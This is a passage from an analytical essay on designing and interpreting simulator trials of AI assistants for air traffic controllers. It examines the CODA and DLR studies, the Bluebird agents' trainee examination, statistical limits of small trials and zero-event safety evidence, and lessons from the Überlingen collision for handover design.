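Today's tools are the obvious baseline, but comparing a new system only with them can't show which part of it made the difference. The JARVIS trial addressed this by comparing a conflict detection tool alone with the same tool plus either advice learned from other controllers or advice based on expert judgement. If controllers do equally well with both kinds of advice, any benefit over the tool alone comes from having advice, not from machine learning. Unmanned Airspace reports that the eight participants worked for three days, and that SESAR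 considered it too early to give even provisional results.

An adaptive assistant should also be compared with a fixed amount of help, which might work just as well. Veyrié and colleagues call for trials that compare CODA with versions that stay in one mode. A stricter test would give some controllers help at the times when CODA had helped someone else. If they did as well as controllers whose own state had triggered the help, the sensors would be adding nothing.

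The team should also run the trigger silently in the baseline condition and record when the assistant would have stepped in. Suppose workload readings taken a few minutes apart correlate at 0.6. A reading 20 points above a controller's average will typically be followed by one 12 points above it, a fall of 8 points without any help. A team that looks only at what happens after the assistant steps in would credit the assistant with that fall.

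### Participants and training

Participants should hold the licence and do the job that the team is designing the assistant for. More runs per person make each person's results more precise, but they do not make four controllers representative of a whole centre. The unit of analysis therefore has to be the controller, not the run.

Controllers who volunteer may like new technology more than their colleagues do. The team can report how many controllers it invited, how many declined, and how those who declined differed in age and experience from those who took part.

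Training matters because a new system can look worse than it is while controllers are learning it, or better while they are still giving it their full attention. The team can continue practice runs until two in a row give similar results, instead of stopping after a fixed hour. It should report how long this took, since a service provider would have to pay for the same training.

CODA's controllers also had to learn the simulator, ESCAPE Light. According to the project, the simulator's screen differs from the ones controllers use at work, and some operational tools, such as coordination panels and automated warnings, may be simplified or missing.

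### Traffic, pilots and the order of runs

The traffic in each condition should be similarly difficult but not identical, because controllers remember conflicts they have already solved. Researchers can make several versions of one scenario by renaming the flights and rotating the map, as the MUFASA team did. They should test the versions on people who will not take part in the trial, to check that none is harder than the others.

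Pseudo-pilots play the flight crews. Each one handles several simulated aircraft, answers the controller by radio and enters the instructions into the simulator. A slow pseudo-pilot makes the controller's job harder, so the team should rotate pseudo-pilots between conditions and log their response times. Pseudo-pilots can also follow a script that includes an occasional wrong readback.

In JARVIS, software played both the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. This gives every controller the same replies, but it leaves out some of the interruptions of real work.

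Practice affects the results whenever everyone works the conditions in the same order. If the baseline always comes first, any improvement from familiarity will look like an effect of the assistant. With two conditions, half the controllers can start with each. With four, the team can use a balanced set of orders:

| Controller | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
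| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. The next four controllers repeat the pattern. Controllers still improve with practice, but this raises performance in all four conditions about equally.

### Planned failures

A trial has to include assistant failures to show whether controllers notice them. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), controllers at ENAC in Toulouse worked three eight-minute phases, one with extra automation, one without it and one with faulty automation. In the last phase, the software marked some conflicts as being dealt with but left them unsolved. These faults are plausible, and every controller faced the same ones.

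However, the faulty phase always came last, so its effects are mixed up with those of fatigue and practice. Early failures would make controllers wary for the rest of the trial. One solution is to save the failures for the final run and include them for only half the controllers, so that the team can compare the two groups at the same point in the trial.

### Measures fixed in advance

Before the first run, the team should choose one or two main measures and write down how it will analyse them. Otherwise it can measure many things and report only those that improved.

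| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Number, duration and smallest distances, from the radar log | A brief, slight infringement and a near-collision each count as one |
| Workload | A quick rating every few minutes and a longer questionnaire after the run | The request for a rating interrupts the work, and a later rating depends on memory |
| Situation awareness | Pause the traffic, hide the display and ask where aircraft are and what they will do next | A questionnaire after the run shows how aware controllers felt, not how aware they were |
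| Communications | Number and length of radio calls | Data-link messages reduce radio calls but not necessarily the thinking behind them |
| Efficiency | Flight distance, fuel burn and deviations from the agreed exit level | A shorter route may leave less room between aircraft |

Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) review such measures in detail in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*. For losses of separation, they list separately how long aircraft are too close before the controller starts to act and how long they are too close while the controller is solving the problem. The distinction matters for an assistant because a long delay before the controller acts suggests that nobody had noticed the problem. They also warn that the number of predicted conflicts depends heavily on the scenario, so two trials with different traffic cannot be compared on that number.

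The team should also specify in the plan when it will exclude someone's data. In the NASA simulation described earlier, Hunt removed the controller who had stopped using the speed tool, although the controller's decision to stop was a result about reliance. A rule written in advance would have kept this controller in the analysis of reliance.

CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024), published eight months before the final trial, set out objectives, success criteria and data sources. It named several candidate questionnaires but left the choice until later. One candidate was NASA-TLX, which asks people to rate six aspects of workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

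### CODA's week in Madrid

The trial took place from 17 to 21 March 2025 at the Technical University of Madrid, on the premises of CRIDA, a Spanish air traffic research centre. Four controllers took part, recruited through IFATCA, the controllers' federation. The plan was for them to work a high-altitude sector of the Madrid centre, from flight level 345 upwards, in runs of about 50 minutes, each followed by ten minutes of questionnaires.

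Bonelli describes three traffic patterns. In one, traffic increased gradually. In another, it decreased gradually, which let the researchers see how controllers recovered from a busy period. The third had two sharp peaks with moderate traffic between them.

The planned timetable had eleven measured runs. Giving each of the four controllers all three patterns would have taken twelve, so that timetable would have left out at least one combination of controller and pattern.

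The baseline came from an exercise in November 2024, in which controllers worked without CODA. The CODA project used each controller's November data to calibrate the sensors for March, which implies that the same people took part in both exercises. Comparing people with themselves is a strength, but all the baseline runs came first, and the plan was to reuse traffic from November with minor changes. By March, the controllers had already worked the sector on that simulator, so practice would favour the CODA runs.

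A second controller played the AI and handled the delegated flights. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz technique, and it is a sensible way to study delegation before the software exists. In the timetable, the two seats swap roles between runs, which suggests that participants took turns playing the AI.

Because a person stood in for the AI, two qualified controllers were sharing the traffic. If the controllers in November worked alone, some of the benefit may have come from the extra person. The participants' trust in the "AI" was also partly trust in a colleague. People and software make different mistakes, so the trial could not show how controllers cope with software's mistakes.

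### What the CODA trial found

Bonelli reports mostly positive results, but several have other possible explanations.

| Outcome | Reported result | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved | More practice with the simulator |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower | More practice with the simulator |
| Mental workload | No significant change | Too few controllers to detect a change |
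| Conflicts in peak traffic | Measurably fewer | A second controller was handling some flights |
| Safety in normal conditions | Maintained | Too little traffic for a difference to appear |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better | More practice with the simulator |
| Throughput | No measurable effect | The scenario fixed how many flights entered the sector |

The trial also found no measurable improvement in cost efficiency. Controllers considered CODA's choice of flights logical and the division of responsibility relatively clear, but thought the interface could be improved.

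Bonelli's presentation describes these results but gives no scores or counts. CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) links to the project's full research report, where readers can look for the size of each effect and the statistical test used.

The reduction in conflicts is the most interesting result for safety, but its meaning depends on how the team counted them. Predicted conflicts could fall because controllers planned better, or because the second controller separated some flights before the software registered a problem. To find out what CODA contributed, a team could repeat the peak-traffic runs with two controllers in both conditions and let CODA choose the flights in only one.

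Bonelli expects CODA to increase capacity. Throughput did not change in the trial, but it could hardly have changed because the traffic sample was fixed. To test capacity, the team would increase traffic in steps, with and without CODA, until controllers reached a workload or safety limit set beforehand.

### Two accounts of workload

In a news item dated 29 July 2025, the project announced "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue" (CODA, 2025). But Bonelli's slides for the project, presented at a conference later that year, describe the change in mental workload as not significant.

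The news item covers all three of the project's exercises, but only the final trial could show that CODA reduced workload, because the other two were a concept workshop and the November simulation, which ran without CODA. The news item may be describing a small fall that was not statistically significant. The slides are the better source on workload in the final trial because they report it separately and discuss why it did not change.

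Bonelli attributes the higher workload to controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. If learning was the cause, workload should fall over further sessions, whereas monitoring would keep it high for as long as controllers feel responsible for flights they have handed over. A longer trial could distinguish the two causes, which would matter to anyone planning to use CODA to relieve overloaded controllers.

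### Tasks in the specification, flights in the trial

For technical reasons, the trial tested the simplified version of CODA described earlier, which handed over whole flights instead of single tasks. The trial therefore does not show whether controllers can keep track of who is doing which task on the same flight.

Readers can easily confuse the specification with the version tested, because Veyrié and colleagues refer them to Bonelli's evaluation for preliminary results. Bonelli does state that the prototype used flights, and reports that the evaluation showed a simple, flight-based version of the adaptation strategy to be feasible and produced guidelines for a fuller one.

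### Why "no significant change" does not mean "no change"

A result is not statistically significant when chance could easily have produced it. In a small trial, many important effects fail to reach significance, as do trivial ones.

Suppose four controllers rate their workload from 0 to 100 with and without an assistant. With it, their ratings change by −12, −6, +3 and +7 points. The average change is −2, and the standard deviation is 8.6.

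standard error = 8.6 / √4 = 4.3

95% confidence interval = −2 ± 3.18 × 4.3 = −15.7 to +11.7

The multiplier is 3.18, instead of the usual 1.96, because a sample of four gives only a rough estimate of how much controllers vary. The interval includes zero, so the change is not significant. But it also includes a fall of 15 points, which would make the assistant a success, and a rise of 11, which could be a reason to abandon it.

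To claim that workload is equivalent, the team must first set a margin, say 5 points either way. Under the usual test, workload counts as equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls within that margin. Here the interval runs from −12.1 to +8.1, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

With the same spread of results and no true difference, the team would need about 27 controllers for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. It would need about 20 if it only wanted to show that workload was no more than 5 points higher. Few projects can recruit that many, but smaller trials can still publish the interval so that readers can judge which differences it rules out.

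Four participants are too few for some statistical tests to give a significant result. For example, if a test counts only whether each controller improved or got worse, all four will change in the same direction by chance one time in eight, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

According to CODA's plan, four controllers were enough to judge whether the concept was viable at its early stage, but too few for statistical significance. The trial was reasonable for that purpose. "Maintained safety" and "no significant change in workload" therefore describe what happened in Madrid and should not be used as evidence that CODA is harmless.

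### DLR's test of one controller instead of two

Hunger and colleagues, at DLR, asked whether one controller with better tools could handle the traffic of a two-person team. In autumn 2023 they compared the two arrangements under two traffic conditions. They used a within-subjects design, in which the same participants worked in all four combinations, so that differences in skill between people would not affect the comparison.

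Six support tools helped the single controller. One drew attention to aircraft that needed action, another automatically accepted coordination requests that caused no conflict, and a third proposed conflict-free routes. The researchers found no negative effect on safety, workload, situation awareness, efficiency or the environment at 80 percent of the sector's maximum declared capacity.

A two-by-two design can also show whether the effect of staffing depends on traffic. These invented workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, illustrate why that matters:

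| | Lighter traffic | Heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| One controller with tools | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Working alone adds a modest 0.45 points on average, but only 0.1 in lighter traffic and 0.8 in heavier traffic. The second controller therefore matters most when traffic is heavy. Reporting only the average would hide this, and so would testing nothing busier than moderate traffic.

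The result at 80 percent of capacity likewise does not show what would happen at 100 percent. Hunger and colleagues recommend further trials with other traffic levels, abnormal situations and several connected sectors. They also assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link and that pilots would reply about as quickly as they do by voice. Real data-link replies are often slower, and a single controller would have to spend more time on the radio if some aircraft lacked the equipment.

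The paper has "increased safety" in its title, but its abstract claims only that there was no negative effect. A confidence interval that excludes any unacceptable loss of safety would support the abstract's claim, but to support the title, the interval would also have to exclude zero improvement.

Its estimate that single-controller operation could raise cost efficiency by 40 percent comes from a theoretical analysis that builds on the trial results. The estimate therefore depends on the arrangement working as well in daily service as it did in the simulator.

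### DIRC and DEMA

DLR claims that controllers using DIRC, its more ambitious assistant, handled up to 125 percent of a sector's declared capacity. That figure is the highest level reached, not a typical one. Declared capacity is also a planning limit with some reserve, so controllers might manage more than that for a while without help. The most informative trial would have the same controllers work at 100 and 125 percent, with and without DIRC, and would stop any run that became unmanageable.

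In the DEMA sessions, controllers tried out delegation and then discussed it. This was a good way to learn how controllers would divide the work and why, and the researchers did not need a large sample to find a misunderstanding worth fixing. To learn whether DEMA reduces workload or prevents mistakes, the researchers would need a baseline, a balanced order of runs and measures that do not depend on the discussion.

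### The human-machine performance envelope

CODA also produced a combined measure of how well a controller and an AI work together. It builds on the human performance envelope, a 1980s idea about the range of conditions in which a person performs acceptably. According to that idea, a high workload may be harmless for someone alert and rested but dangerous for someone already tired.

CODA's version, the human-machine performance envelope, has three parts. Sensors supply estimates of workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress. Questionnaires cover trust, acceptance, the clarity of explanations and situation awareness. System logs record the results, including flight paths, safety and the number of instructions. Bonelli calls the envelope "a strong indicator of controller-AI collaboration" and suggests using it to adapt automation in real time.

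Combining the three kinds of evidence is a good idea, because each can mislead by itself. A single number, however, can hide a conflict between them. Here two hypothetical versions of an assistant receive scores out of 100:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | 60 | 75 |
| Questionnaires | 60 | 80 |
| Results from logs | 90 | 70 |
| Index with equal weights | 70 | 75 |
| Index with half the weight on results | 75 | 74 |

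Version 2 scores higher if the three parts count equally, although its traffic results are much worse. If traffic results count for half, version 1 scores slightly higher. The team therefore has to fix the weights before the trial and always publish the three parts separately. A loss of separation should count as a failure regardless of the index score.

For some parts of the index, a higher value also isn't always better. If the team treats trust as good, more trust raises the score, even though trusting an unreliable assistant is a hazard. Controllers also can't rate their trust in an assistant during a baseline run without one, so the trust ratings have no baseline.

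The full index is also hard to use during a shift, because it includes questionnaires that controllers fill in after a run. A live version would have to rely on sensors and logs, and the team would have to validate it separately. If the live version determines when CODA helps, the team also needs a different measure to judge whether the help worked.

To show that the index indicates good collaboration, the team needs a separate measure of collaboration. Scores on another teamwork questionnaire would probably correlate with the index because controllers who like the system give high ratings on both. It would be better to have experienced controllers watch recordings and score the collaboration without knowing the index values or the trial condition.

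*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* partly takes this approach for the original, human-only envelope. Twenty controllers took part, but technical problems corrupted the data from three, leaving seventeen for analysis. The researchers estimated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from brain activity and modelled how these factors influenced one another. The resulting index correlated strongly with performance, and the five factors were more closely connected when controllers performed well.

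The result is encouraging, but the measure of performance was not fully independent. It combined an expert's score with the controllers' own satisfaction and how quickly they answered a pop-up question each minute. A quick answer may show only that the controller had a free moment. The formulas for workload and effort, two of the five factors, also use the same frontal brain signal, so some connection between them is built in. About a fifth of the brain data was too contaminated by movement and other disturbances to use, and the researchers filled the gaps with synthetic values.

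None of this tests CODA's index, which adds questionnaires and logs. A convincing test would fix the index's formula using one group of controllers, then use it to predict blind expert scores for a new group. The formula should also predict those scores better than a measure that is much easier to collect, such as the number of aircraft in the sector.

### Developers testing their own system

In most of these trials, the people who built the system also evaluated it. They know it best, and few others have the funding or access. But they make many small decisions, such as how to word a question or whether to repeat a run that had problems, and their hopes for the system can influence these decisions and therefore the result.

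Under CODA's plan, its coordinator, the Italian company Deep Blue, would prepare the questionnaires, lead the debriefings and analyse the results. IFATCA, which helped to find the controllers, was also a project partner. Controllers and simulation staff were to discuss each run together afterwards. These discussions are a good source of ideas for improving a prototype, but they also let one person's opinion affect how others rate the next run.

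A small project can reduce these risks without hiring a second research team. It can interview controllers individually until the last run is over, and only then hold a group discussion. Someone from outside the project can score the recordings without knowing which condition each one shows. The team can also remove the names from its data and ask another research group to repeat the main analysis before the results go into a press release.

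## What simulator results can prove about safety

When developers report that a simulator trial maintained safety, they usually mean that no aircraft came too close together. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, applied a stricter standard to two AI agents that control simulated traffic without human help. It gave them the practical examination that NATS sets for trainee controllers. Both agents failed on safety even though they kept the aircraft apart.

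### Two AI agents take the trainee examination

New NATS controllers start with a five-month course called Area Basic, in which they work through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting this course for software agents, helped by 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They assessed the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not on communication or human factors, which the course also grades.

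The examination consists of three thirty-minute simulator exercises that neither trainees nor agents see beforehand. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and gives the evidence. A certified assessor then reads all the reports together and decides whether each area is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

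Such grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. To check this, the team replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors scored each run independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that two people rank the runs identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures are nearly the same measurement, because for m instructors with no tied scores

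average Spearman = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58. Randomly shuffling the scores produced clearly lower agreement, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. Still, 0.59 is only moderate agreement. If 0.59 is the reliability of one instructor's grade, the standard formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for the average of three instructors' grades and 0.91 for the average of seven, so a borderline grade deserves a second opinion. The instructors also work for NATS, a partner in the project, although they applied a standard from the British regulator's training requirements.

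The exercises contain carefully placed conflicts, and a simulator in which aircraft fly slightly differently could remove one or create another. The team therefore fed the instructions from 46 recorded trainee runs on the college's simulator into Bluebird's simulator and compared the flight paths. The average error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically, depending on the exercise. Instructors thought errors of up to 2.5 miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts. At least 92 percent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

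This comparison shows that one simulator reproduces another for the kinds of instruction that Bluebird's simulator supports. The project has also built a "digital twin" of the real sectors that the London Area Control Centre handles, which includes the uncertainty in how aircraft fly. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) makes a separate case for the twin's accuracy, using measurements.

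### No losses of separation, but a failing grade

The Hawk agent follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training materials. The Falcon agent uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its plans for all the aircraft and keeps the better ones.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
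| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, but the assessor found "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

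Hawk improved in everything else between the two rounds. In January, for example, it failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level. The developers changed its rules, and in August every aircraft reached its level. But the retest appears to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had already read the assessor's comments on them. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

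To "ensure" separation means giving fail-safe clearances, which keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. In the earlier example, an aircraft is climbing through level 310 towards an airliner at level 340. Suppose the two will be 5 nautical miles apart in two and a half minutes and would meet half a minute later. If an agent clears the lower aircraft straight to level 360, whether they stay separated depends on how fast it climbs.

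| Rate of climb | Level when the aircraft are 5 miles apart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet a minute | 360 | 2,000 feet above the airliner, safely separated |
| 1,500 feet a minute | 347.5 | 750 feet above it, a brief loss of separation |
| 1,000 feet a minute | 335 | 500 feet below it, reaching level 340 just as they meet |

Stopping the climb at level 330 keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet below the airliner at any rate of climb. But in a simulator where every aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, both clearances produce no losses of separation. Carvell and colleagues explain that a fail-safe plan must also allow for the weather, slow responses from pilots and any other relevant uncertainty. This may be part of Falcon's difficulty, because nothing leads an algorithm that searches for efficient paths to leave a margin unless its objective rewards one.

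Service providers have a similar problem with their own statistics. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), published by CANSO, the association that represents them, argues that losses of separation are an increasingly poor guide to collision risk. Aircraft may stay legally separated only because somebody intervened at the last moment, and a pair that is slightly too close may already be flying apart. CANSO proposes a complementary measure called time to conflict. Software projects the paths of each pair of aircraft, assuming nobody intervenes, and estimates how soon and how closely they would pass.

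This measure would give a trial far more data, because it can flag thousands of encounters a day at a service provider, whereas losses of separation are rare. It is also closer to what the Bluebird assessors were looking for, since both depend on what would happen without another instruction. But a projection of the current path would show the climb at 2,000 feet a minute as safe. A team would have to repeat each projection with slower climbs and later responses to find the clearances that are safe only by luck.

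### What zero events can show

Suppose an agent loses separation at random, at an average rate of r times an hour. The chance that it does so zero times in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. After N hours with no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore

r = 3 / N

Falcon's three exercises lasted 1.5 hours, so the upper bound on its rate is 2 losses of separation an hour. An agent with that rate would still complete the examination without a loss of separation 5 percent of the time. The instructors' comments were more informative than the count of losses because they covered every clearance as well as the outcome.

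Even a larger trial can leave the bound far above the rate of losses reported in real traffic. An illustrative trial of 30 hours in one sector, with an average of 15 aircraft at a time, covers 450 flight hours. If no aircraft lose separation, the bound is 3/450, or about 0.007 per flight hour. A chart by EASA for 2010 to 2014 shows reported losses of separation in its member states below 200 per million flight hours, or 0.0002 per flight hour. The bound from the trial is more than 30 times higher. To bring it down to 0.0002, the team would need 15,000 flight hours, or 1,000 hours in the sector, without a loss of separation.

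Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the hours are independent, and fifteen aircraft in one sector share the same controller and weather. If the team runs one traffic sample ten times, it learns much less than it would from ten different samples, and a deterministic agent would do the same thing each time. Exercises also contain more conflicts per hour than ordinary traffic, so a rate measured in them can't be applied directly to a working sector.

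Safety targets for accidents are far stricter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, uses a "target level of safety", the highest rate of fatal accidents it accepts from a given cause. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a Eurocontrol guidance document, gives the target for mid-air collisions en route as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension. This allows five per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation, and the same for each of the two horizontal directions. The target covers more than the traditional causes within air traffic management.

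Other targets have a different scope. In the vertical dimension, MIDRMA, which monitors this risk in the Middle East, applies 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to technical risk alone, such as errors in how aircraft hold their height. Europe's overall figure for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which *Quantitative Safety Levels* describes as the basis for national targets. A team that claims to meet a target level of safety should therefore state which accidents and causes it has counted.

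By the same formula, showing a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁹ would take 600 million flight hours without a fatal accident. One simulated sector with 15 aircraft at a time would need about 4,600 years to accumulate those hours. Bluebird's digital twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so a thousand copies at that speed could finish in just over eight days. Computing time is therefore manageable for an agent that works alone, but the simulation can contain only the hazards that its developers included, however long it runs. When the assistant works with a controller, the trial has to run at the controller's speed.

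### From a loss of separation to a collision

The number of losses of separation in a trial can't be compared directly with a target for fatal accidents, because most losses of separation end harmlessly. Blajev (2025), in *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities*, used reports from service providers across Europe to trace how far 97 serious en-route incidents from 2024 developed. Four ended before they became conflicts, and the other 93 got past the controller's normal means of keeping aircraft apart.

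| Remaining protection | Incidents that reached it | Ended there | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller acts to prevent a collision | 93 | 31 | 62 |
| Airborne collision avoidance (TCAS) | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| The pilots see and avoid each other | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Chance, which Blajev calls "providence" | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Some of the incidents in the "ended there" column needed no action at that stage. Of the 18 incidents stopped only by chance, 17 involved an aircraft entering restricted airspace, where other users often fly without the transponders that TCAS needs. The other involved a flight without a working transponder.

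These shares can't serve as probabilities because the sample contains only serious incidents and leaves out the many that controllers resolved early. They also vary from year to year. In 2024, controllers failed to stop 67 percent of the incidents that reached them at this stage. The share in 2023 was 43 percent, according to the Network Manager's *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* for that year.

The sequence still shows what a safety estimate has to include. In the simplest model, the collision rate is the rate of losses of separation multiplied by the share that gets past each protection and by the chance that the two paths actually meet. With invented values:

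0.0001 × 0.1 (controller) × 0.1 (TCAS) × 0.5 (pilots' eyes) × 0.01 (paths meet) = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Suppose an assistant halves the number of losses of separation, but controllers supervising it react more slowly and fail to resolve three times the proportion of those that remain. The collision rate then rises by 50 percent. In a trial that counted only losses of separation, the assistant would appear to have made the sector much safer.

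The incident data also suggest where an assistant could help. In 50 of the 97 incidents, the controller cleared one aircraft and overlooked another close by, often just 1,000 feet above or below. Software that checked every clearance before the controller gave it could catch many such errors. But in 17 of the 50, the display showed an aircraft in the muted colour used for flights that don't concern the controller. Assistants that mark delegated flights in a similar way could make this problem worse. The controller in Maastricht had this problem when an aircraft emerged unexpectedly from "a sea of blue".

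### Überlingen and combined failures

Multiplying the shares is valid only if the protections fail independently. A single cause can weaken several at once, as it did before the collision over Überlingen in 2002. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators BFU, states that many of the controller's usual safeguards were missing before the two crews received conflicting instructions.

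Technicians at the Zurich control centre were reorganising its sectors in the computer system that night. The radar was running in a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert, and nothing on the controller's screen showed that the alert was missing. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two screens and two radio frequencies, and was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

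| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes 8 seconds | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to telephone Zurich but can't get through |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both aircraft descend |
| 32 seconds | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
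| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but overlapping transmissions prevent the controller from hearing it |

At least five problems occurred together at Überlingen. A controller in a simulator could probably have coped with any one of them, so testing them separately would have given a reassuring result. Testing every combination is impractical. Ten possible problems make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a single 50-minute run for each group of three would take 100 hours. A team can narrow down the combinations to test by looking for problems with a common cause, such as the loss of several systems during one maintenance job.

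Rare combinations of failures can account for much of the total risk. Suppose that in normal conditions 1 percent of losses of separation are resolved by neither the controller nor TCAS. In a degraded control room, the controller notices none of them and conflicting instructions make TCAS fail half the time, so 50 percent go unresolved. If only 2 percent of losses of separation happen in the degraded control room, they still make up about half of the unresolved ones. A trial with all the equipment working would miss that half of the risk.

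Two of the report's recommendations apply directly to assistants. BFU recommended that the workstation show when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that audible warnings continue until the controller acknowledges them. A team can test how well an assistant signals the loss of a function by switching one off during a run and timing how long controllers take to notice.

An assistant that sends instructions to aircraft is also another possible source of conflicting orders. Pilots have to follow TCAS, so the assistant must stop instructing an aircraft once TCAS has ordered it to climb or descend. But word of that order may reach the ground late or not at all. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it, and BFU recommended that aircraft transmit these orders to the ground automatically. A simulator that sends the assistant every TCAS order immediately would hide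 this problem.

### Night shifts, routine and new traffic

The Bluebird examination was deliberately simpler than real control. The agents sent instructions as text through a software interface and could send several at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one pilot at a time and check each readback. The researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. All aircraft had working transponders, and the team could turn off the wind if an agent was not ready for it. These simplifications are sensible for an early test of an agent's decisions, but they remove many of the situations in which real incidents begin.

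Trials with people have other gaps. Runs of about 50 minutes, as in CODA's trial, show little about the last hours of a night shift or about a sector that has been quiet for a long time. Blajev found reports of too little work in four of the 97 incidents, and only chance stopped two of them. Four incidents are too few to estimate a risk, but enough to justify testing quiet traffic as well as busy traffic. Another nine incidents involved a change of controller at the workstation, which does not happen in a short run with the same person throughout.

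After long use of a reliable assistant, controllers may check it less and take over from it more slowly than they did in the simulator trial. Even the months-long simulations that Kirwan suggests would only partly reproduce this change.

The traffic will change too. CANSO cites an FAA forecast that the number of American drones weighing more than 55 pounds will rise from 4,314 in 2024 to 44,740 by the end of 2029. Testing an agent only on airliners doesn't show how it will handle aircraft that fly slowly, circle over one area or respond differently when the radio link fails. The assistant may also change the traffic. If the service provider uses it to raise a sector's traffic limit, the trial has to include that higher level.

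### Handing an aircraft back

An assistant that controls aircraft needs a safe way to stop controlling them. DLR's DIRC returns an aircraft to the controller when a situation exceeds its limits, and gives the reason. In a student research project at DLR, *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, Diedrich (2026) compared designs for this handover in three situations: a conflict that the software can't solve, a partial failure that affects its control of altitude, and a pilot's request for another level. Air traffic experts judged prototype displays of the designs in a workshop, and the project also included an online questionnaire.

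The study recommends handing back both aircraft in a conflict at the same moment. If the controller received only one, the software could still move the other while the controller was working out a solution. A countdown helped show when the handover would begin. Diedrich found no advantage in letting the controller and the software share control of one aircraft. This is a reason to be cautious about dividing the tasks on a flight between them, as CODA's specification does. But the evidence is rankings, ratings and comments. To learn how long a controller takes to regain control, researchers would have to interrupt the controller with a handover in moving traffic.

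Diedrich also lists the latest points at which the assistant should hand an aircraft over to the controller, including a TCAS alarm, a short-term conflict alert and an emergency code from the aircraft's transponder. By then the controller may have too little time to resolve a conflict. Suppose the controller needs 5 seconds to notice the handover, 30 to understand the conflict and choose a solution, and 20 to give the instruction and hear the readback. If the aircraft then needs 50 seconds to respond and change its level by 1,000 feet, the whole process takes 105 seconds.

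| Conflicts handed back together | Time until the last one is solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 seconds |
| 2 | 155 seconds |
| 3 | 205 seconds |

Each extra conflict adds 50 seconds, because the controller has to think and speak about one at a time. A short-term conflict alert gives about 120 seconds' warning, which is enough for one conflict but not for two. The times are illustrative, but they show why a trial has to include the failure of an assistant that is handling several aircraft, which is a much harder test than handing a single flight back to the controller in light traffic.

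ARGOS, Eurocontrol's prototype, addresses this by choosing solutions that keep the traffic safe for a certain period if something unexpected happens, which gives the controller time to get back into the work. According to Diedrich, the designers had in mind cases such as an aircraft losing its data link or failing to carry out a clearance within two minutes.

The NATS standard for trainees serves the same purpose. If every clearance is fail-safe, an agent can stop at any moment and leave the controller some time to take over. In the six cases where Hawk had not ensured separation, a controller who took over at that moment would have faced an unresolved problem, even though Hawk later solved it. Developers can measure how much time a controller would have by stopping the agent at thousands of random moments, letting the simulated traffic continue without instructions, and recording how long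 it takes for two aircraft to lose separation. They can then compare these results with the time controllers need to take over in real-time trials.

### What simulators are good at

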